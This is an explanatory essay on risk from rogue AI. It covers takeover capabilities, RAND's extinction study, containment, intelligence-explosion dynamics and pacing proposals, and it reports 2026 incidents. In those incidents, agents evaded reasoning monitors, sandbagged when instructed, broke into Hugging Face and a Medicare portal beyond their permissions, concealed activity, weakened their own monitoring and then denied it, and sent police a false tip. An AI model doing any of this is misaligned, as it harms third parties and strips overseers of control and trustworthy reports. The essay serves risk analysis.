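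Good evidence is scarcer for manipulation than for hacking or biology. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards by having it run online influence campaigns on simulated people. Its score fell in the range for the second of the company's levels of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and scores on the test appear to be near the maximum. Real people might be harder or easier to fool. A more realistic test would involve manipulating members of the public, which is hard to do ethically. OpenAI's ratings for Astra cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, but not manipulation.

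### Secrecy and spreading

An AI that can only hide is harmless. Secrecy matters because almost every takeover plan takes time, and people can stop most of them early if they find out. Secrecy is also the ability for which the evidence has recently become more worrying.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on tests, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. When they told it to carry out sabotage, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors.

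The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model and reached a similar view. It found that Astra can do much more reasoning than its predecessor without writing anything down, and that some phrases in its written reasoning are hard to understand. The institute concluded that this could help Astra evade monitoring, but it didn't have time to test whether the model can do so.

Astra's ability to evade monitors has limits. Its control over its written reasoning falls considerably as the reasoning gets longer, and OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in innocent-looking text. A short act of sabotage might therefore go unnoticed, while a campaign lasting months would leave a lot of reasoning for monitors to read. The tests mostly measured what Astra could do when told to evade monitors, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break security rules of its own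 accord.

Anthropic's assessment has shifted in the same direction. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledged that these might be stronger than the company believed. Mythos 5.1, released weeks later, was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing a hidden side task undetected. Anthropic judged that this did not increase the risk further, but it had already raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

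Secrecy is most dangerous in an AI that people already trust. Anthropic's main concern about misaligned AI is a model that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act alone and conceal it at least moderately well. Such a model could do something irreversible that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, such as weakening the security around its successors. A company can change how much people rely on the model and what it has access to more easily than it can change the model's abilities.

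No monitor reads an escaped copy's reasoning any more, but the copy has to hide its payments, network traffic and machines from strangers who may be looking for it. Astra's 52 per cent in Irregular's exercises is more relevant here than its control over its written reasoning.

An AI that only copies itself to other computers is a nuisance, like an ordinary computer worm. But if the AI has other plans, spreading means people can no longer end them by seizing one set of servers.

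### Self-improvement

A confined AI that makes itself smarter is still confined at first, and it can't use its new intelligence to do damage until it has some way to act. But it might move from High to Critical in biology between tests, or become so good at hiding its abilities that the next test misses the change. Ratings can also change quickly when people make the improvements. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November.

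### RAND's study of extinction

Which of these abilities would an AI need to kill everyone? RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of that question in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led it, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They did not estimate probabilities or ask whether an AI would want to kill people, only whether it could succeed. They also set a strict standard, under which the collapse of civilisation didn't count if some people survived and could rebuild the population. They worked through three threats:

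- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. The team concluded that some people would most likely survive.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought that engineered diseases could probably come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
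- **Geoengineering.** Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. Some industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could do it. That is less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, but the AI would have to get it made without international monitors stopping it.

The hypothesis therefore held for nuclear weapons but not clearly for the other two. The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident, but could not rule it out.

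They also identified four things an AI would need: the goal of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because society would collapse well before everyone was dead, and the AI would have to find the survivors without power companies or factories. The team thought the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally, but he opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for epidemics, and research on AI safety.

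An AI would not have to kill everyone to take control, and conquerors rarely do. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nearly nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control by force, threats or deception could cause extinction afterwards, by any method and over any length of time. In each of RAND's scenarios, humanity survives because the survivors are free to hide, organise and rebuild, and people under an AI's control would not have that freedom.

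This is a strong objection to treating the study as reassurance about AI takeover, but it doesn't show that taking control is easy. Germany had an army in the Netherlands to enforce the surrender, and most Dutch people expected to live through the occupation. A bounded AI has no army, and people who thought it meant to kill them all would have little reason to give in.

Another objection is that an advanced AI might find a fourth method that three researchers didn't think of. That is reasonable for an AI far beyond human ability. But a bounded AI would probably have to use tools that human experts understand, so a list of known threats is a sensible place to start.

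### Power, chips and repair

Of RAND's four requirements, the ability to carry on without people is the one AI is furthest from meeting. An AI needs electricity every second, working pumps and fans every hour, spare parts every few weeks, and new chips every few years. People provide all of these through an economy that also has to feed them and get them to work.

Electricity would fail first. Most power stations need fuel deliveries and all grids need maintenance, and a data centre's backup generators usually hold only a few days' fuel. An AI that had prepared could run a small site on solar panels and batteries for much longer. Its next problem would be broken hardware. If it started with 100,000 chips and a tenth of those still working failed each year, it would have half of them left after six and a half years and about 12,000 after twenty. To stop the decline it would have to make chips,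 which requires some of the most complicated factories ever built, supplied with machines and purified materials from many countries.

An AI would therefore need only enough power and hardware to last until it had built a complete economy of its own, and enough robots to do the building. Models have begun to make progress on parts of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics tests and three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. But designing a device is far easier than running the mines and factories needed to make it, and no AI can yet keep even one data centre running without people.

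An AI's weakest ability limits how much improving the others adds to the danger. Suppose a takeover plan requires an AI to break into key systems, stay hidden, and then keep running without people, and its chances of managing these are 90, 20 and 5 per cent, each assuming the previous step succeeds. The plan then has a 0.9 per cent chance of working. Perfect hacking would raise that to only 1 per cent, while a 50 per cent chance of running without people would raise it to 9 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring about permanent takeover, since the fastest recent progress has been in hacking, but not about attacks by an AI that doesn't need to survive, because those can skip the last step.

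An AI could also try to keep people working for it. Technicians at a power station don't know what each customer does with the electricity, and most would keep a data centre running if the pay arrived and nothing looked wrong. An AI that depends on people therefore has a reason not to kill them, though not to leave them in charge. People could resist by refusing to work, as long as they knew what was happening and could afford to stop.

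This dependence will weaken as companies automate. If they fill power stations, warehouses and chip factories with general-purpose robots, an AI that is good at hacking could take control of both the buildings and the robots that maintain them. People would at least see this change coming, because companies can't build and install millions of robots in secret.

### What containment can handle

The table gives judgements of how well containment would work against each ability, assuming that people control the AI's surroundings at the start and are competent but not perfect. "Suffices" means people could normally stop the AI by restricting its access or switching off its machines. "Strained" means these measures might work but could easily fail, and "fails" means they would no longer end the danger. The first judgement in each row is for an AI that is very good at that ability and ordinary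 at the rest, which in several rows goes beyond what models can do today.

| Capability | Level in late 2026 | Containment against this ability alone | Containment against a dangerous combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Very high, but weaker at avoiding detection | Strained, because most barriers are software | Fails if the AI also spreads and hides faster than people can find it |
| Biological weapons | Helps novices with known threats but can't replace top specialists | Suffices, because the AI can't do laboratory work | Fails once the AI has persuaded or paid people to release a pathogen |
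| Manipulation | Uncertain, for lack of tests on real people | Strained, because people control the off switch | Fails if the people in charge protect the AI |
| Secrecy | Rising, and sometimes enough to evade monitors | Suffices, because hiding does no harm by itself | Strained if people also rely on the AI and give it wide access |
| Spreading | Works in laboratories, but no known full escape | Strained, because people may miss some copies | Fails if the copies also hide well and run on stolen machines |
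| Running without human maintenance | Absent | Suffices while people can still enter the site and switch it off | Fails if the AI can also keep people out |
| Self-improvement | Substantial help with research, but people still direct it | Strained, because test results go out of date | Fails if the AI gains the other abilities before people notice |

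## Why an intelligence explosion changes the threat

Test results for a runaway AI soon go out of date, but the argument that an explosion makes a rogue AI far more dangerous goes further than that. It has four premises:

1. A runaway AI gives less warning, so people need to have their defences ready beforehand.
2. It surpasses people by a wider margin, so it is more likely to succeed.
3. People can't correct their mistakes by trying again.
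4. A single system is more likely to end up alone at the top, with no rivals to check it.

The comparison is between AIs that are equally rogue, since an explosion doesn't by itself turn an AI against anyone.

### Warning and response time

Suppose people need 30 days to notice a threat and respond to it. A threat that starts on 100 servers will have spread to about 140 by the time they respond if it doubles every 60 days, and to 6,400 if it doubles every 5 days.

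Speed also affects how many chances people get to respond. Suppose they lose control once the threat has grown tenfold. The slow threat takes about 200 days to grow that much, which leaves time for six attempts of 30 days each. The fast one takes 17 days, so people lose control before they finish their first attempt. To limit it to 1.4-fold growth, they would have to respond within two and a half days. An automatic cutoff, already installed and tested, could work that quickly, but a committee that first had to agree on whether there was a problem probably couldn't.

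The example doesn't specify what is doubling. Shutting down 64 times as many servers is mostly more of the same work, but software that is 64 times better may give the AI abilities that nobody planned for. The example also ignores that growth can slow if the AI runs out of customers or chips, and that people might get faster in an emergency. If the AI is still on machines that people control, they may be able to switch it off whatever its size.

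It also leaves out secrecy. A threat that doubles every 60 days and stays hidden for a year grows about 68-fold, slightly more than the fast threat grows in 30 days. A bounded AI that hides well can therefore grow as much before people find it as a runaway AI that they find almost at once.

An intelligence explosion may give more warning than a hidden bounded AI, but most of that warning comes before the explosion starts, from measurements like METR's and from the construction of new chip factories. Once the explosion is under way, people have much less time to work out what is happening.

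Forethought illustrates the difficulty by imagining that the technological progress of the past century had happened ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. AI advisers could help, but people would still think at the same speed, and parliaments would still meet on their usual schedules. Some defences, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow institutions, are feasible only if people start on them before the explosion.

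### The size of the margin

A wider margin makes any given plan more likely to work and makes possible some plans that a weaker AI would never have thought of. Mennen adds that it makes a badly specified goal more dangerous. Suppose a company tells an AI to reduce customer complaints. A modestly capable AI might hide the complaint form, which somebody would soon notice. A far more capable one could suppress complaints in ways that nobody at the company would recognise. Mennen therefore expects alignment to be easier without an explosion, because the AI would be less able to exploit the difference between what its developers asked for and what they meant, and the developers would be more likely to notice when something goes wrong.

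How much greater intelligence helps an AI depends on the obstacle. In an old forum discussion of whether an AI could take over the internet, one sceptic argued that the smarter side doesn't always win in computer security. If programmers have proved that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, no attacker can find one, however intelligent. Others replied that such security was rare in practice, that careless users let attackers in anyway, and that an AI could earn money and buy computers instead. An intelligence explosion therefore helps an AI most against obstacles that depend on human ingenuity, such as a security team's ability to spot an intruder.

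The same sceptic argued that an escaped AI is much less of a threat if it improves more slowly than human civilisation. Suppose its hacking is 50 per cent better than the defenders' tools and improves by 20 per cent a year, while the tools improve by 50 per cent a year. The tools catch up in less than two years, and the AI then falls further behind. A runaway AI improves faster than the tools, so its lead keeps growing.

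This argument implies that a slowly improving AI has limited time, but it can still do a lot of damage in that time. The argument also assumes that the defenders can trust their own AIs. Another participant objected that if nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe, any AI strong enough to help against the rogue will also be a rogue. This objection is too pessimistic about today's models, which already find flaws for people to fix, but it could be true of much more capable ones.

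### Learning from failure

Engineers make most technologies safe by correcting faults after small failures. One such failure occurred when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in led OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that the company might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt to the new capabilities.

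In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, took the incident as a warning about speed. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If companies need a year to correct the faults this small failure revealed, and the new abilities arrive in six months, the fixes will come too late.

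An intelligence explosion would make this problem much worse. By the time a company had found a fault in one model and developed a fix, it might be using a model several generations newer, and the fix might not work on it. With a bounded AI, a method that detects the developer's copy should keep detecting escaped copies, at least until they learn to avoid it.

Whether people get a second chance depends on how much damage the AI can do before they stop it, and speed is only one factor in that. Even a bounded AI can do something that nobody can undo, such as starting an epidemic. If a runaway AI misbehaves early, while it still runs only in its developer's data centre, people may still be able to try again.

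### One system at the top

When progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in ability, as in Kokotajlo's argument about warships. Suppose two companies are three months apart. If AI software doubles in effectiveness every year, the leader's AI is about 19 per cent more effective. If it doubles every month, the leader's AI is eight times as effective. An intelligence explosion could therefore put one AI far ahead of its rivals even if the race was close when the explosion began.

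Without an explosion, there would probably be many AIs of similar ability. One of Mennen's readers pointed out that if AI reached roughly human level and then stalled, companies would sell it all over the world for different purposes. Mennen agreed that leaving this out was an important oversight and added a note. The reader also thought that people might keep up with such AIs for a time by working with them or by connecting their brains to computers, which would hardly be possible in an explosion.

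The leader in an explosion might still have close rivals, because published research and theft would shorten its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that as AI improves, an advantage in computing power increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and manpower, because more chips can run more AI researchers and workers. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. On this reasoning, a company that started its loop second but had far more chips might overtake the first. But rivals would not restrain the leading AI if their own AIs joined forces with it, as Karnofsky feared.

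### Mennen's practical conclusions

Mennen concluded that containment is probably more useful against an AI that has not gone through an intelligence explosion, and "pretty much hopeless" against one that has. Looking for ways to interrupt an explosion as it begins might still be worthwhile. Because risks without an explosion don't involve a sudden jump in ability, they should be easier to predict and to deal with at the last minute. People preparing far in advance should therefore put a disproportionate share of their effort into the risks from an explosion.

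The conclusion about containment seems right for any AI that people would want to use. An AI that could send its developers only one number a day would have few ways to escape, however intelligent it was, but it would be nearly useless. An AI that does research needs code, data and people who act on its results, and each is a possible way to escape.

The advice on preparation depends on which defences people can set up quickly. A cloud company can close an account within an hour, but a hospital may need years to replace insecure software. Some defences, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, help against both bounded and runaway AI. One reader added that people can both give an AI good goals and confine it.

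Mennen also suggested reducing the chance that an explosion comes before an AI is able to take over. One way might be to build AIs whose goals nobody has written down explicitly, since such an AI might decline to build a successor, for the reasons Salib gives. But it would probably also be harder to align with human values. Today's language models are already like this, and companies are using them to build their successors anyway.

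### Why the distinction may matter less

*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, by Soares and Bensinger, answers critics who asked why Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, spent so much time on the subject. They say that many people around 2008 doubted AI could ever go far beyond human ability, and recursive self-improvement was a good argument that it could. In their view, the important conclusion was that AI would far surpass people, and it might do so by another route. For example, if the first general AI had a very complicated and untidy mind, it might work out how to build deadly nanotechnology before it worked out how to improve itself. Soares and Bensinger still thought there was a decent chance that self-improvement would play an important role early on.

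One reader disputed this history because MIRI, under an earlier name, had planned to build a self-improving AI. That plan makes self-improvement more central to MIRI's early thinking than the essay suggests, but it doesn't affect the claim that AI could be catastrophic without self-improvement.

The nanotechnology example looks weaker now than it did in 2022, because an AI can help train a better one without understanding its own weights. But the broader objection is still good, because if people improve AI fast enough, defenders face the same short warnings and wide margins as they would if the AI had improved itself.

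People could also lose control gradually to many AIs, without an intelligence explosion or a single rogue AI. Suppose a bank lets an AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, a ministry lets another draft its budgets, and an army lets several more plan its supplies. Each decision is sensible and easy to reverse at the time. Twenty years later, the people who knew how to do the work have retired, AIs check the work of other AIs, and any country that went back to human judgement would fall behind the rest.

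None of the four premises describes this case. There is plenty of warning, no AI is far ahead of the others, and people have many chances to change course. But even people who can respond within 30 days could end up unable to take back control if they never decide that a response is needed.

### From bounded to runaway

A bounded AI might also become a runaway one by capturing enough computing power. As estimated earlier, repeating one of the largest training runs of 2025 would take at best about four months on 10,000 chips. An AI that started with 100 chips and doubled them every 60 days would have 10,000 after about 13 months. It might need fewer. Forethought estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability was falling roughly threefold a year in 2025. If that continued and the AI could copy the new methods, it would have enough chips after a little over ten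 months.

An explosion would take more than one successful training run. Each new model would have to be better at research than the one that made it, and the AI would have to hide and defend its hardware throughout and accept the risk that its successors might not share its goals. This route is difficult, but its possibility gives people another reason to shut down an escaped AI while it is small, since an AI that never gets thousands of chips can't start an explosion this way.

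The AI's developers are more likely to start an explosion, because they already have the chips, the staff and a commercial reason. In that case a bounded AI could do great harm without escaping. If it worked as a researcher inside the company, it might influence the training of its successors or weaken the security around them, and the explosion would greatly increase the effects of that small act of sabotage. Carefully monitoring bounded AIs inside a company can therefore also make an explosion less dangerous.

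### Stopping the loop early

Unlike a bounded AI, an intelligence explosion depends on a loop in which each new model helps develop the next. As long as the loop runs on a company's own chips, people can slow it by postponing the next training run, keeping each new model out of research for a while, or giving research fewer chips.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two measures of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies have to "slow down enough to navigate it safely", but that stopping or pausing AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic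 will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The other measure is a waiting period. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency extend the period. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the whole process of developing better AI.

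Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, but it works more like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each neutron leads to fewer new ones. A waiting period makes each round of improvement take longer, which gives people more time to react, but it doesn't make the rounds smaller.

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the six-week training delay would postpone them by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime.

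Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model separately to see how waiting periods would affect when superintelligence arrives. The delays are short because a company that can't use its newest AI model for research can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
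| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
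| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

All these figures are very uncertain, and the figures for waiting periods assume that companies observe every wait throughout the takeoff. Even so, they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reached a similar result with simpler arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If an AI is six generations from being unstoppable, and no progress happens during each 14-day wait, people gain 84 days.

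The training delay may still be worth more than the estimate of two or three days suggests. Its main purpose was to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could matter even if the delay postpones nothing. Six weeks is also a real sacrifice when leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But one reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how outsiders could tell a real pause from a normal gap between training runs, in which the company used its chips for later stages of training.

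A limit on computing power could give governments more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor check the figures, and move most of the chips away from research on new capabilities. In their example, the share used for this research falls from 64 to 19 per cent. They estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to agree on more lasting measures.

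A cap on AI R&D compute slows research at once, while a waiting period before deploying new models has more effect later, when each new model contributes more to research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore presents combining the two as the ideal.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different limit, based partly on perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to go beyond a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other measures, partly because companies could manipulate the score.

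Whether one company should stop by itself depends on how its rivals would react. One of StanislavKrym's readers gave an example in which things go well 80 per cent of the time if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60 per cent if a competitor does. Stopping alone then looks worse than continuing. But if a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance to 95 per cent, stopping becomes the better choice when it has more than about a 57 per cent chance of persuading the others to slow down too. Häggström rejects this kind of calculation, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

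Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He thinks a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter.

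There may be little time to arrange a pause. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects AI to automate much of AI research in 2027, and argues that if alignment remains unsolved, avoiding catastrophe may require a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. The loop of AI improving AI is easiest to stop while the research still needs people and runs in data centres they control. If an AI gets enough hardware elsewhere to continue the loop by itself, its developers can no longer stop the loop by postponing their own training runs.

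## When containment is not enough, and what fighting an AI would involve

In most losses of control, the AI still runs on hardware that its developers can switch off. An agent that deletes the wrong files is briefly out of its user's control, but the user can close the program.

### Degrees of lost control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found that governments and experts use "loss of control" for very different events. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies applies the term whenever people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that definition, loss of control has arguably already happened, for instance when a coding AI wiped a company's database despite instructions not to change anything. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus use the term only when people have no clear path to regaining control.

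Apollo's researchers proposed three degrees:

- In a deviation, the AI causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- In a bounded loss of control, it causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- In a strict loss of control, the harm is as severe and permanent as it could be, as in human extinction.

"Bounded" here describes the loss, not the AI. A bounded AI could cause a strict loss of control by releasing a sufficiently deadly disease, while a runaway AI might cause only a deviation if engineers caught it in its first hour.

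To set the boundaries, the researchers read 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough for the damage to be estimated in dollars. They rated these for severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A deviation becomes a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies. Damage in the 12 scenarios ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so none was a deviation, and four ended in extinction.

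The researchers used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. This matters for containment because their graph can't distinguish an AI that does enormous damage in an afternoon, until a technician unplugs it, from one that does little harm but that nobody can remove. Their definition of persistence is more useful than their measurement. It covers both stopping the AI from doing more and stopping what it has already set in motion, while switching off the machines achieves only the first.

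Isolating machines and revoking access are enough to contain a deviation, almost by definition, but they come too late for a strict loss of control. They stop working at some point in the middle degree, between these two, and the amount of damage doesn't reliably show where that point is.

### Four tests

Four questions give a better guide.

1. **Do people still control the hardware?** They do if they can switch off or disconnect every machine the AI runs on, whether or not it cooperates. A stolen copy on a rented server passes this test as long as the cloud company can close the account.
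2. **Can they find every copy?** Suppose copies run at 20 sites, and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding all 20 is only about 12 per cent.
3. **Does the AI resist?** An AI that gets round an obstacle to finish its task is disobedient, but it isn't yet resisting removal. It resists if it acts to keep people from stopping it, for example by hiding copies or disabling monitors.
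4. **Can it outlast a shutdown?** It can if it keeps running, or starts again, after people have cut its power, network or income for as long as they can bear to. People depend on the same power lines and networks, so this is partly a contest of endurance.

Fighting begins when people have lost control of some of the hardware and the AI resists. If they have lost the hardware but the AI doesn't resist, they face a long clean-up, as with an old computer worm. If the AI resists on machines they still control, they have an urgent containment problem, but they can cut the power. Whether a fight can end depends on how well the AI spreads and hides, which may let it survive a search, and on whether it can run without people, which may let it survive all other attempts to stop it.

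### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents caused the most serious of the known cases. In May, agents in several training runs started leaving one another messages in an internal system, although they were supposed to work alone, and some gained internet access that OpenAI had not given them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team saw signs of this in late May, but that the people who later led the response didn't grasp its significance. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the system. Engineers rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents could again message one another and access the internet.

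The agents were working on a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. From 10 July, some of them looked for answers on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the next few days they broke into dozens of its machines and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without help from OpenAI, whose own alarm went off on 19 July. The next day OpenAI connected the alarm to the break-in. It stopped the tests, locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. The attack did not help the agents. Most already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the test would reject those answers.

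The message board also gives some evidence on whether AIs would side with one another against people, which Karnofsky's argument depends on. The agents were not united, but the group was not easy to break up. Some divided up the work and called themselves a "swarm". One hesitated to run unauthorised code, then went ahead after another agent posted permission. Others read the board, judged the activity unethical and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

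The breach of an Australian government site was smaller but took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent had the job of researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from government emails:

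- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had found the breach while reviewing billions of old agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency uses for tips from the public. Nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed that the portal had a flaw.
- Nine days after the email, the prime minister's office learned of the incident.

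OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. The agency therefore had to fix a flaw but did not have to remove an intruder. The government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

The false police tip involved a weaker model and no hacking. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police an invented eyewitness account. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions forbade logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September. Associated Press'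 *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police heard about it on 7 October and found that their system had marked it as spam. Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In four cases, a testing partner's mistake had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company missed one case, from January, until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Each case involved a single copy of Claude, which Anthropic says never tried to hide what it had done. But Claude's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation doesn't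 fully explain the attacks, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. In separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the same model went beyond its permitted actions in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

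On the first test, people kept control of the hardware running the models in every case. The agents sent commands to other people's servers, but the developers or testers could switch off the machines the models ran on. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) noted at the end of July that none of OpenAI's agents had left the company's network. There were therefore no stray copies to find, and no agent could have kept running after a shutdown.

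The answer on resistance is less clear. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to conceal their behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of them later denied it. The agents did this during coding tasks, and OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Weakening a monitor to finish code isn't an attempt to survive, but it does leave people less able to stop whatever the agent does next.

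All these incidents appear to be deviations, and containment worked, but slowly. A slow response is safe only if the AI isn't growing. The table shows how much an AI would have grown before its developer found it, at two rates from earlier examples, 42 days for copies that pay their own rent and four days for an AI that spreads across household devices.

| Incident | Days until the developer found it | Growth if copies double every 42 days | Growth if copies double every 4 days |
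|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 8 | 1.1-fold | 4-fold |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 | 2.4-fold | About 12,000-fold |
| False police tip | 72 | 3.3-fold | About 260,000-fold |

The companies also found most of these cases by searching their own records. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two more cases "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. Nobody keeps such records of an escaped copy, so investigators would have to rely on what its victims noticed. Hugging Face did notice an intruder, but the Australian agency and the Philadelphia police did not.

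### Three ways to attack an AI that has spread worldwide

Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, has also considered a case in which all four tests come out badly. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat to humanity or the American government. It examines what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

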